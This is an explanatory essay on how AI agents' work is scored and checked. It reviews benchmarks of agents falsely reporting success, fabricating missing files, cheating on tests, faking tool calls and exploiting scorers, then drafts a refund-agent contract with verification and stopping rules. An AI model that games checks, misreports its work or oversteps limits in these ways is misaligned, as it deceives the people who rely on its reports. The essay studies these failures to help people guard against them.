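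Most of these episodes wasted developers' time and reduced their trust in the agent, but damaged nothing. However, the developers had to catch the problems themselves. Among problems with a logged resolution, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only about 3% of cases.

### When the work cannot be done

In OverclaimBench, the agent could have read the files. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 200 tasks that the agent cannot complete, for example because the tool that opens files is disabled or the requested document does not exist. An honest agent would therefore have to report failure.

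They define the dishonest result with a short inequality:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report and τ is its trajectory. Φ is a judgement of whether the task succeeded, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The inequality holds only if the report reads like a success and the trajectory shows a failure. Guo and colleagues call this "upward deception", after the way subordinates mislead their bosses, but the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

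With the file reader disabled, the eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier, failed to report the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average. GPT-4.1 failed to report it least often, at 27.5%, and Kimi-k2 most often, at 97.5%. When the file opened but did not contain the answer, the average rose to 76.4%. When asked to download and analyse a document that did not exist, models wrote a fake version and saved it under the requested name in 45% of cases. This count is lenient, because the researchers treated an agent as honest if it hinted anywhere in the file or the answer that the contents were synthetic. GPT-5's rate on this task was zero because, although it still often wrote a file, it said that the file was made up.

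For someone writing criteria, the most useful finding is that strict answer formats increase unreported failures. Many of the tasks told the agent to choose one of several options, or to reply only with a small structured record. Dropping that requirement for three of the models lowered the share of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-v3.1-terminus, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. This also weakens the headline figures a little, because an agent told to answer only A, B, C or D has no permitted way to say that the file wouldn't open, so some of what looks like concealment is obedience. If the invented shop made its agent fill in a form whose only options were "refunded" and "not owed", the agent would give false answers whenever the payment system was down.

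Explicit instructions not to guess and to report anything abnormal reduced the problem further but didn't eliminate it. Advani also found false success on existing benchmarks, where nobody had broken anything on purpose.

### Shortcuts that satisfy the grader

Comparing an agent's report with its trajectory exposes false reports, but an agent can reward hack without reporting anything false. To measure reward hacking, researchers build tests with a known wrong way to get a high score and check which agents use it.

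ImpossibleBench, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. No program can satisfy both, so an agent that passes must have followed the tests instead of the instructions or interfered with the tests, and no one has to judge its motives. The drawback is that a sensible programmer might decide that the test was broken, repair it and tell the client, and counting every pass as cheating would include that case.

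*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests agents on building models that predict something from tables of data. The tables the agent can see contain a planted pattern that makes prediction easy, but the held-out data do not. The agent can still do the task honestly, without using the pattern. An agent that relies on it will score well on the visible data and worse on the held-out data, and the gap between the scores reveals the shortcut.

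The broadest test of this kind is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It puts agents in thirteen environments, plus two chat settings, across ten categories that run from mathematical research to board games. Each environment has an assignment that implies honest work, a clue that leads to a shortcut, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one, the agent plays a geography game and must use what is visible in a photograph to work out where it was taken. The photograph's metadata point to a file that contains the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is fine, but trying to read the file is cheating, even if the attempt fails.

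An agent's stated intention may be weak evidence of what it will do. In one case, Claude Opus 5 was asked to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After a checking tool rejected seven designs in a row, the agent searched for a colleague's submitted designs. It then wrote that passing these off as its own "would misrepresent my actual capabilities" and that it would work independently, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

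Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 46% and GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The other five agents cheated between 70% and 78% of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated most. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) covered a different set of models and put Astra lowest at 48.2% and Grok 4.6 highest at 81.5%.

The overall cheating rate hides large differences between tasks. It is the plain average of ten category scores, one of which measures how far a model shifts its estimates towards what the user believes, rather than counting cheating attempts. Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of the professional assignments. Astra never cheated in a drawing competition but always did in tedious arithmetic. A buyer who wants an agent to write client reports would learn more from the score for the relevant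 category than from the average.

The newest example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives scores ranging from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging whether the runs counted as cheating really were.

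### Why the rates differ so much

Someone who read only the headlines could conclude that agents mislead people 80% of the time, or 1% of the time. Much of the gap comes from differences in what each study counts and what it divides that count by.

| Study | What counts as bad | Share of what | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | The report denies or leaves out unread files | Reviews with an untouched file | 59% and 96% |
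| Guo and colleagues | The answer doesn't mention that the file would not open | Tasks with a disabled file reader | 27.5% and 97.5% |
| Phan and colleagues | The agent tries the shortcut | Runs, averaged over ten categories | 11% and 78% |
| Gray Swan | The agent cheats | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% and 62.8% |

The first two rows count only runs in which something had already gone wrong. If Smyth and colleagues had divided by all 1,140 runs, their 80.4% would have been 54.6%. Both figures are correct. A manager can use the 80.4% to judge how far to trust an agent that has fallen short, and the 54.6% to estimate how often to expect a misleading report.

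The tests also differ in how much they tempt agents to cheat. CheatBench combines difficult work with a clue to the answer, which is uncommon in everyday work. Three models appear in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker, and all three do better in the tracker: Opus 5.5 scores 4.1% there and 11% on CheatBench, Grok 4.7 scores 50.9% and 78%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 62.8% and 75%. Opus 5.5 does much better than the other two on both tests, while Grok and Gemini swap places. Three models are too few to settle much, but the results suggest that large differences between agents carry over from one test to another and small ones may not.

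How often a model cheats can also depend on its harness, the software around it. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in an average of 41.6% of CheatBench runs in its developer's own harness and 96.6% in a general-purpose one (these averages leave out the chat category). For GPT-6 Astra, the two figures were almost the same. A company that puts a model into its own harness therefore shouldn't assume a published rate still applies.

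The evidence conflicts on whether capability explains the rest. On matched tasks, Phan and colleagues found that the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed fewer planted clues than newer agents and used fewer of those they noticed. But AISI found no tendency for stronger models to cheat more, and attributed the differences to training. AISI's explanation fits better with the low score of Opus 5.5 and with Google's record in the tracker, where the newer Gemini 4 Neon scores 8.0%.

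### Can an agent cheat if nobody stated the rule?

Most CheatBench prompts don't forbid the agent to open the files it is penalized for opening. This is the most serious objection to the benchmark, because employers often want an agent to look through a shared folder for earlier work. Just before it changed course, Opus 5 described the colleague's protein designs as possibly "useful prior art", and in many laboratories they would be useful.

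Phan and colleagues deliberately left out an explicit ban on cheating. They argue that an interviewer expects the candidate's own work without listing every way of cheating, and that an explicit ban would turn the test into one of following instructions and hint that someone was checking. They agree that what counts as cheating depends on context. For example, an agent may consult an existing mathematical proof for an ordinary request, but not when the point is to see whether it can find a proof by itself. Some of their environments do contain an explicit rule, such as an interview that forbids the use of code.

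But their own results give the objection some force. An earlier chess test by Dean Valentine asked agents to beat the best current chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues made a one-sentence change, asking agents instead to show their chess ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. Agents that meant to cheat regardless would not have responded so strongly, so some of the original cheating must have come from uncertainty about what the task allowed.

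But unclear rules don't explain all cheating. In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with the request than without it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested stronger wording on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a ban, agents cheated in 33.0% of attempts. With a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate dropped to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. AISI's tasks had clear rules, yet GPT-5.4, one of the five models tested, had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

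CheatBench is best read as a measure of what agents do when the instructions leave the rules to common sense. The one-line instruction at the invented shop, for example, doesn't specify whether the agent may copy the amount from a colleague's earlier refund instead of working it out from the order, and the shop might be happy with either. An owner who has written down her limits should expect a lower rate of cheating than CheatBench reports. In Kouremetis's study, the wording removed about three quarters of the cheating, but the remaining quarter is a reason to check the work as well.

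Kouremetis also shows how much cheating can inflate a score when nobody checks for it. Before any ban, agents passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of their passes came from shortcuts.

### Agents that studied the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed motivated mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked, more than by stealing the answers.

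That priority makes sense for an agent whose behaviour follows the score, though it would be odd for anyone who wants to solve the task. Knowledge of the scorer tells the agent what will pass, so it is useful beyond the one test an answer key covers. The circumstances were extreme compared with those of an office agent with a refund tool, because the test was about breaking into systems and OpenAI had reduced the agents' usual safeguards.

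Checking an agent's report against its trajectory assumes that the trajectory is accurate. That assumption is safe when separate software records each tool call and its result, and much less safe when the agent can write to the record. Smyth and colleagues, citing METR's report, note that the agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories, and that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

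### Signs a reviewer can look for

A reviewer with the agent's report and a trustworthy trajectory can look for these signs in a few minutes. None of them proves the work is bad, but each is a reason to look further.

- The report says "all" or "every", and the tool calls don't cover the whole list. Smyth and colleagues found that runs with this mismatch also missed more of the planted defects.
- The report never says what the agent covered. This was the usual way for Grok-4.6 to mislead, and a search for false statements would not have caught it.
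- A precise answer follows a failed look-up. In one of the logs that Guo and colleagues reproduce, the agent records "Dose found: None" for a blood-thinning drug and then goes on to give a dose.
- The figures come from a different file than the one the user named. When Guo and colleagues made the right file unreadable and left a similar one beside it, models silently used the substitute in 53.6% of cases on average.
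- The report contains a long list of achievements with tick marks, and an unfinished part of the task turns up under "limitations" or "future work". Greenblatt saw both habits often, and warns that such write-ups also persuade AI reviewers.
- The agent says that a test or a deployment succeeded, but the trajectory has no output from it. Many of the false reports that Tang and colleagues collected had turned an unverified state into a claim of completion.
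- The lead agent repeats what its helpers told it and has opened nothing itself. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on such claims without verifying them.
- The number that the user asked for has improved, and something next to it has gone. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

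## Writing the contract

The owner of the invented shop has given her agent a one-line instruction, "resolve refund requests". To replace it, she has to make a series of decisions that are easiest in a fixed order, starting with the customers and ending with what the agent should do when it gets stuck. If she started with whatever the dashboard already counts, she would probably write an objective to fit the count. Her contract will be incomplete, as all contracts are, but it can settle the cases that come up every week.

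### Start with what would be different

An objective describes what would be true if the work had gone perfectly. For a shop's refunds, every customer who was owed money would have the right amount back, and everyone whose request was refused would know why. This objective doesn't mention tickets, messages or the agent, so it would still make sense if a clerk did the job by telephone. "Answer all refund emails" doesn't work as an objective because it describes the shop's procedure.

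She also has to decide how broad to make the objective. "Customers trust the shop" is closer to her reason for giving refunds, but nobody could use it to decide whether a particular request went well. "Issue refunds promptly" is easy to apply, but an agent could satisfy it by paying people who are owed nothing. Her objective is between the two in breadth, so it leaves out some of what she cares about, but she can apply it to a single request.

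### From activity to outcome

The next step is to write down the chain from the agent's work to the objective. An *activity* is something the agent does, such as reading an order. An *output* is what the activity produces, such as a refund instruction sent to the payment provider or a ticket marked "resolved". An *outcome* is a change for the people the work was meant to help, in this case money back on the customer's card. Other outcomes may follow months later, such as another order from the same customer.

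A large gain at the start of such a chain can shrink to very little by the end. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured this in software, following more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved batches of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and their releases (packaged versions users can install) by 30%.

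Nobody has to game anything for this to happen. Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In their model each stage combines what came from the stage before with further human effort, and they estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what that number means:

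Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

X is the amount of code, H is the human effort and Y is what the team ships. All three start at 1. If human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises Y by 21%, and no amount of extra code can raise Y by more than 26%.

The last link looks weaker still. Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves. Still, a manager would report that output had nearly tripled if they counted commits, or had risen 30% if they counted releases.

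### Choose the link to score

The owner should score the latest link that she can observe in time and attribute to the agent. These two conditions usually make it harder to measure what matters most, as the invented shop's options show.

| What she could count | When she knows | What else affects it | How the agent could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | At once | Very little | Write more messages |
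| Tickets marked "resolved" | At once | Very little | Change the status |
| Completed refunds that match the amount owed | After two working days | Faults at the payment provider | Take easy requests and leave the rest |
| Customers who order again | After three months | Prices, deliveries, the season | Refund people who are owed nothing |

Late outcomes are slow, and they are also noisy. Suppose the current agent gets 88% of refunds right and a new version gets 95% right. Suppose too that 40% of customers with a correct refund order again within three months, against 30% of the others. The two versions then produce repeat-order rates of 38.8% and 39.5%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of requests each version must handle before the owner can expect to see the difference:

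n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the gap between them. With the payment records, n is about 250, so at 1,000 requests a month the shop could test both versions in about two weeks. With repeat orders, n is about 78,000, and testing both versions would take 13 years.

Attribution causes a different problem. A coding agent scored on releases would lose points whenever a human reviewer went on holiday, so its developers would learn little about the agent from the score. If they scored it on commits instead, it would gain points for code that nobody ships. A sensible thing to score may be a change that a reviewer has accepted and that still works a week later, although a lenient reviewer would make this measure less reliable.

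For refunds, the completed payment is the best criterion. The agent can do little to fake it as long as it can't write to the payment provider's records. But the shop can't see the customer's bank statement to confirm that the money arrived, and the payment result comes two days later than the ticket status. The owner can keep watching repeat contacts and disputed charges for signs that the payment records have missed something.

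### Name what must not be sacrificed

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that effort will move away from whatever the score leaves out. The owner can look for these omissions by imagining a hard-working stranger who takes the criterion literally and doesn't care about the shop. The stranger could refund everyone who asks, pay the wrong person or pester customers to withdraw difficult requests. Each of these suggests a limit to write down, and Kouremetis's tests showed that written bans help.

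Every limit has a drawback, though. If the agent must get approval for any refund above £20, the staff will spend their day approving refunds. The owner should save her strictest limits for harm that she can't easily undo or that the main criterion wouldn't reveal. A refund to a stranger's account is hard to undo, and the main criterion wouldn't reveal it.

Where possible, software outside the model should enforce the limit. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying and testing agents in companies, the model proposes actions and a separate system authorises and executes them. A payment system that blocks large refunds will do so even when a customer has talked the agent into issuing one.

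### Evidence, verification and sign-off

A claim that work is done contains several smaller claims. In the talk *What Does Done Even Mean?*, Dotta (2026), who created the agent-management software Paperclip, suggests recording them separately. The record names what the agent produced, the scope, the standard, the evidence, who verified the work, who can sign it off, what risk remains and what happens next. Dotta has a product to sell and offers no measurements, but the list is useful because it helps people catch disagreements early. For example, a code change may be ready to merge but not ready to announce to customers.

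For each refund, the evidence might be the order, the policy rule that applies and the payment provider's reference number. More evidence makes errors easier to find, but somebody has to read it, and an agent can produce pages of it. Records that another system creates anyway are better evidence than the agent's own account of how careful it was, and they take less work.

The contract should also cover missing evidence. Song gives the example of a small program that shares out electrical power between two data centres. The demand is 600 kW, one site has 400 kW available, and the other site's record is missing. A common programming shortcut treats the missing record as zero, so the program reports a shortage of 200 kW that may not exist. Song proposes labelling every look-up as resolved, empty, failed or out of date, and letting the agent reach a conclusion only when every required item is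 resolved. The demonstration has three cases and no language model, so it shows that the rule is sound but not how well agents follow it. In the shop, the agent should not tell a customer that she never placed an order just because its search for the order failed.

Verification and sign-off are different jobs. The verifier compares the evidence with the standard and should not be the agent that did the work. The person who signs off accepts responsibility for acting on the result. Dotta warns that when a human does both jobs for every request, high volume leads to "verification theater", in which people approve work they haven't examined. The owner could let a program compare every payment and ask a member of staff to examine the mismatches and a random sample.

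### Say when to stop

If an agent's instructions allow only success, it will have to guess when it can't complete the task. Song distinguishes three alternatives that instructions often conflate. The agent can *abstain*, withholding a conclusion because evidence is missing or contradictory. It can *escalate*, handing the decision to a responsible person, or *clarify*, asking the customer what she meant. Recording these separately helps the owner find problems, because frequent abstentions suggest a problem with the shop's data, while frequent requests for clarification suggest a confusing form.

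Stopping rules also need a budget. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team discovered the loop when a $47,000 bill arrived.

If the agent hands over to staff too readily, they end up doing its work, and if it does so too rarely, it gives customers guesses. The contract can define when a handover is acceptable, but the agent will hand over in those cases only if doing so doesn't lower its score.

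### Contracts that others have written

American government agencies have bought services on similar principles for decades. Under the long-standing approach of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a performance-based contract describes the results an agency needs and lets the contractor decide how to achieve them. It also sets measurable standards, such as for quality or timeliness. A quality assurance surveillance plan specifies which work officials will inspect and how. For office cleaning, the standard might be that every bin is empty at eight in the morning, and the plan might call for an inspector to check 20 random rooms a week. Drafting the plan alongside the standards makes the buyer consider who will check the work. The shop owner never considered this, so 108 wrong or missing refunds went unnoticed.

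A developer at Anthropic built a system in which agents write the contract themselves. A planning agent turns a short request into a product specification, and a building agent implements it in sprints, each devoted to one feature. Before coding each sprint, the builder proposes what it will make and how to verify it. An evaluating agent reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a "sprint contract". The evaluator later clicks through the running program and reports anything that differs from the contract.

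The developer tested the system by asking for a program for making retro video games. A single agent produced one that looked about right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The fault was in the code that connected the characters to the game, and nothing on the screen showed it. The full system planned 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint alone had 27 criteria. Its games worked, apart from small flaws such as a wall that the developer couldn't jump over. The full system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

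One developer's report on one request can't show how much the contracts contributed, because the full system also had a planner, an evaluator and a far larger budget. When a stronger model, Opus 4.6, came out, the developer removed the sprints that the contracts had been built around, but kept the planner and the evaluator. The evaluator was still useful. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found a recording button that switched on and off without recording anything.

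Another weakness of a sprint contract, for the shop's purposes, is that neither party is the customer. Two agents could agree on 27 testable criteria for a feature nobody wanted. A person who knows the objective should at least read the contract.

Ye and Tan's Agent Contract is more formal. It has seven parts:

C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

These cover the inputs, the outputs, the skills the agent may use, its budget of resources, its time limit, the criteria for success and the conditions that end the contract. Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it has met add up to at least a threshold θ:

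Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

The symbol 1[φᵢ] is 1 if the agent meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Suppose the refund agent gets 0.4 for a correct refund and 0.2 each for a polite message, a tidy record and the right ticket category, with a threshold of 0.6. Under this rule, it can fulfil the contract without returning any money, because the last three criteria add up to 0.6. A criterion that captures the objective should be required, whatever the others add up to.

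The evidence for Agent Contracts mostly concerns token use. Ye and Tan gave pairs of coding and reviewing agents 70 programming problems, once with a contract and once without. The contract capped them at 50,000 tokens and three rounds, while the other runs had no token limit and up to six rounds. With the contract, average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with the contract and 60.0% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real drop in accuracy. The caps protect well against runaway loops, but the experiment showed no sign that they improve the work.

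Song's behaviour contract suits the refund agent better because its acceptable outcomes can include an abstention or an escalation. A contract in Ye and Tan's scheme ends as fulfilled, violated, expired or cancelled from outside, so it has no obvious outcome for an agent that stops because it can't establish what a customer is owed. The five parts of Song's contract are the preconditions and required evidence, the request, the set of acceptable outcomes, the procedure for judging them and the operating limits. Song also wants each contract to cover a single important decision and to have a named business owner who approves it. But the longer of Song's two case studies uses constructed numbers, and no controlled trial has tested the method.

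### Paying per outcome

Some companies now charge customers only when their AI performs. OpenAI reportedly offers this arrangement to some large customers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* (2026). The same article cites a warning from the payments company Stripe that a sale may result from marketing or the season instead of the software, so the parties need explicit rules for attribution.

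Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out the pricing terms for Fin, the customer-service agent described earlier. (Its maker, Intercom, has since renamed itself Fin, as ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn* reports.) As of August 2026, most outcomes cost $0.99, with at most one charge per conversation. If a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, the conversation counts as an "assumed resolution" and the business pays. The business doesn't pay if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question. Fin also removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. As written, that rule does not cover a customer who telephones instead or disputes a charge with her bank.

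If the invented shop had bought its agent on these terms, and no customer had come back, it would have paid $891 for the 900 requests marked resolved, including about $107 for the 108 customers with missing or wrong refunds. The seller would earn the same $0.99 for each of those customers as for any other, so the price gives it no reason to check whether the money arrived. It may have other reasons to check, since a shop that discovers the problem can switch sellers.

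The details can differ even within one company's terms. On Intercom's own platform, a customer may ask for a person, be asked for more information and then go silent. Sher counts this as a resolution and charges for it if the business has switched on the setting that collects such information. Under the terms that Fin publishes for businesses on other companies' support software, a request for a person counts as unresolved when a colleague joins the conversation. Those terms also specify that silence counts as a resolution after 24 hours.

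Intercom once charged only for resolutions. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), it explained that some work, such as a disputed transaction, should end with a human, and that it would now also charge when Fin completes a procedure that the business has set up to end in a handover. This change is sensible, because a seller who earns nothing from a handover has a reason to avoid one. But it also moves the charge towards the start of the chain, because a completed procedure is an output, even if Intercom calls it an outcome. Intercom still earns nothing when a customer unexpectedly asks for a person, so it still has a reason to avoid those handovers.

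After 72 hours without further contact, the rival company Zendesk also has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent met the request. Conversations that pass are called "verified" resolutions, and those that fail are called "contained". Customers pay for the verified ones, according to Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge*. This check should catch evasive answers and abandoned conversations. It would probably not catch the shop's 108 failures, because the text of each one ends with a polite confirmation that the refund has gone through.

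It would be better to base the seller's fee for refunds on the payment record. The shop could pay for each completed refund of the right amount, and the same for a justified refusal or handover, so that the seller has no reason to prefer one answer over another.

### A bad contract for the refund agent

Suppose the owner's first attempt at a contract reads:

> Close tickets within 24 hours.

She has a good reason for it, since customers dislike waiting. But it scores an output that the agent controls completely, and doesn't mention money. The deadline makes this worse, because a refund takes two working days to show as completed and an agent that waited to confirm one would break the contract. If the payment system isn't responding with an hour left, the agent can comply only by closing the ticket anyway. The contract also doesn't specify who is owed a refund, what the agent may not do or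 whom it should ask, and nobody is assigned to check.

### A better one

The next version is longer but still fits on two pages. Its names and figures are invented. Each clause has a permanent number, as Song recommends, so staff can retire a clause without changing what the other numbers refer to.

> R1. Objective. Every customer who is owed a refund has received the right amount, and every customer who is not owed one knows why.

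This clause is for cases that the rest of the contract doesn't foresee. No program checks it directly, but it gives the staff a basis for saying that the agent met every criterion and still did the wrong thing.

> R2. Scope. This contract covers refund requests for orders placed on the shop's website. The agent passes all other requests to the staff.

Orders from market stalls or resellers may follow different rules and be kept in different records. A narrow scope leaves more work for people, but it keeps the agent from handling cases the owner hasn't written criteria for.

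> R3. When the shop owes a refund, the task is done if, two working days after the agent submits the refund, the payment provider's record shows one completed refund to the original payment method, for the amount owed under the returns policy that applied on the order date.

This part of the contract matters most. "Completed" rules out a refund that the agent has only requested. "One" rules out paying twice, which might happen if the agent retries after an error. Requiring the original payment method protects against a fraudster who asks for the money to be sent elsewhere. The order date determines which version of the policy applies, which prevents arguments when the policy changes.

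> R4. If the shop does not owe a refund, the task is done when the customer has received a message that gives the policy rule, the fact about her order that triggers it, and a way to ask a person for a review.

Without this clause, the agent could score well only by paying. Refusals are harder to check than payments because no money moves, so the clause requires a specific rule and a specific fact that somebody can look up.

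> R5. Ticket status. After submitting a refund, the agent marks the ticket "awaiting payment". Only the checking program or a member of staff can mark a ticket "resolved".

Under this clause, the agent no longer grades its own work. The 108 failed tickets would have stayed at "awaiting payment" for two working days and then gone to a person, provided the program could calculate the amount owed.

> R6. Limits. The agent confirms that the request comes from the customer who placed the order. It does not press customers to withdraw requests, and it does not tell a customer that a refund is complete before the payment record shows it. The payment system blocks refunds above the price paid and holds refunds above £200 until a staff member approves them.

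The identity check guards against what Advani called "corrupt success". The ban on early confirmations addresses the false messages, and the customer loses nothing, because the agent can still truthfully tell her that it has submitted the refund. The owner looked at past orders and chose £200 so that the staff would be sent a handful of refunds a day. She can change the figure.

> R7. Evidence. The agent records the order number, the policy rule, its calculation of the amount and the payment provider's reference. When a look-up fails, it records the failure and does not treat it as an empty result.

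With four items, someone else can redo the decision in a minute or two. The agent writes the calculation, and a mistake in it helps show what went wrong. But the payment record has to come from the provider.

> **R8. Verification and sign-off.** A program compares every refund with the order and the payment record. Each week, Priya in accounts rechecks 30 randomly chosen requests, including refusals and handovers. The owner signs off the monthly results and is the only person who may change this contract.

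The program checks everything it can calculate, and Priya looks for other problems, such as an unfair refusal. If 12% of requests went wrong, a sample of 30 would have only about a 2% chance of missing the problem entirely. It would usually miss a fault that affected 1% of requests, so the owner is accepting some risk to keep Priya's review to a few hours a week. Only the owner may make changes, following Song's rule that whatever improves the agent may not alter the criteria used to judge it.

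> **R9. Asking, handing over and stopping.** If a request is ambiguous, the agent asks the customer. It hands the request to the staff if evidence is missing or contradictory, a payment fails, the customer asks for a person, or it has made 20 tool calls. It includes a note of what it found and what is missing. A handover that meets these conditions is an acceptable result.

The note makes a handover valuable because it lets the staff begin where the agent stopped. Without the cap on tool calls, the agent might keep retrying a broken payment system all night. The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to stop, so it has less reason to claim success falsely.

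> R10. Time. The customer receives a first reply within 24 hours. Within two working days of receiving all the information it needs, the agent submits a refund, refuses one or hands the request over.

This keeps what was reasonable in the bad version. The deadlines now apply to steps the agent controls, so it can meet each one honestly even when the payment system is down.

### Details to leave out

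The better contract doesn't specify which record the agent should open first or how it should word its messages. Adding those details would reassure some owners, but each one is another chance to be wrong. Suppose every compulsory criterion has a 2% chance of containing a mistake that would reject good work. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with five criteria and about 42% with 27.

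A wrong detail in a specification can also spread to everything built on it. Anthropic's developer feared this and told the planning agent to avoid detailed technical instructions. The specification defined what the builder should deliver and left the method open. Even a decorative phrase can affect the work. When the developer wrote in the web design criteria that the best designs are "museum quality", the designs began to look alike.

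Copying facts into a contract is the easiest mistake to avoid. If the owner had written "refund items returned within 14 days" and the shop later extended the period to 30 days, the agent would follow its contract and keep refusing refunds for items returned on day 20. R3 refers to the returns policy for this reason. Song's contracts leave out tool names for much the same reason, so that engineers can replace a tool without changing an agreement about refunds.

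Leaving things out can also cause problems. Song points out that a coding assistant fills every gap in its instructions with its own default, which nobody reviews until it fails. Anthropic's builder attempted less when it received only the short request, without a specification. To decide whether to include a detail, the owner can ask whether she would reject a correct refund that the agent reached some other way. She would object if the agent skipped the identity check, so the contract should require that check even though it concerns method. The contract doesn't need to say whether to read the policy or the customer's order first, because she wouldn't mind either sequence.

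She will get some of these judgements wrong. Song suggests starting with one contract for one decision, testing it on 8 to 20 written situations, and adding more machinery only after real use shows a need. For the shop, those situations could include a closed card account, a gift returned by someone other than the buyer, and an order that appears twice.

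## Choosing evidence that a program can check

Clause R3 of the shop's contract defines a finished refund by the payment provider's record. A program can read that record, but it could more easily read the agent's closing message or the ticket. The table ranks six kinds of evidence from least to most informative about whether the agent achieved the objective.

| Evidence | What it misses | How an agent could satisfy it without doing the work |
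|---|---|---|
| The agent's own message | Anything the agent leaves out or gets wrong | Write "refund complete" |
| A file exists | Whether the contents are true | Save a neatly filled-in form |
| Tests the agent can see | Cases outside the tests | Handle only the tested cases |
| Held-out tests | Qualities that nobody thought to test | Find a copy of the tests |
| The end state of a database | How the agent got there and what it told people | Leave the database alone when no change is due |
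| Confirmation by an independent party | Whatever that party can't see | Ask before the party can know the answer |

Few jobs offer all six, and the order is only a rough guide. A good set of held-out tests can reveal more than a database check on the wrong field.

The message and the file rank lowest because the agent writes both. A program that only checked that the file existed would have passed every fake document that the agents in Guo and colleagues' tests saved under the requested name. The program could instead open the file and compare a figure in it with a source that the agent did not write, such as the order total in the shop's database.

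### Tests that the agent can see

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how much visible tests overstate the quality of long programs. Their 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON, about 1,500 lines long in the reference solution, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features that the specification already requires. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test asks for both in a single query. The measure is a subtraction:

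Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed)

Agents usually passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on held-out tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores. Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000, although length alone predicts the gap poorly.

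In one case, an agent asked for a C compiler wrote a real one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The software managing the run selected versions by their visible scores, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table. A developer who picks the version with the best test results without reading the code could make the same choice.

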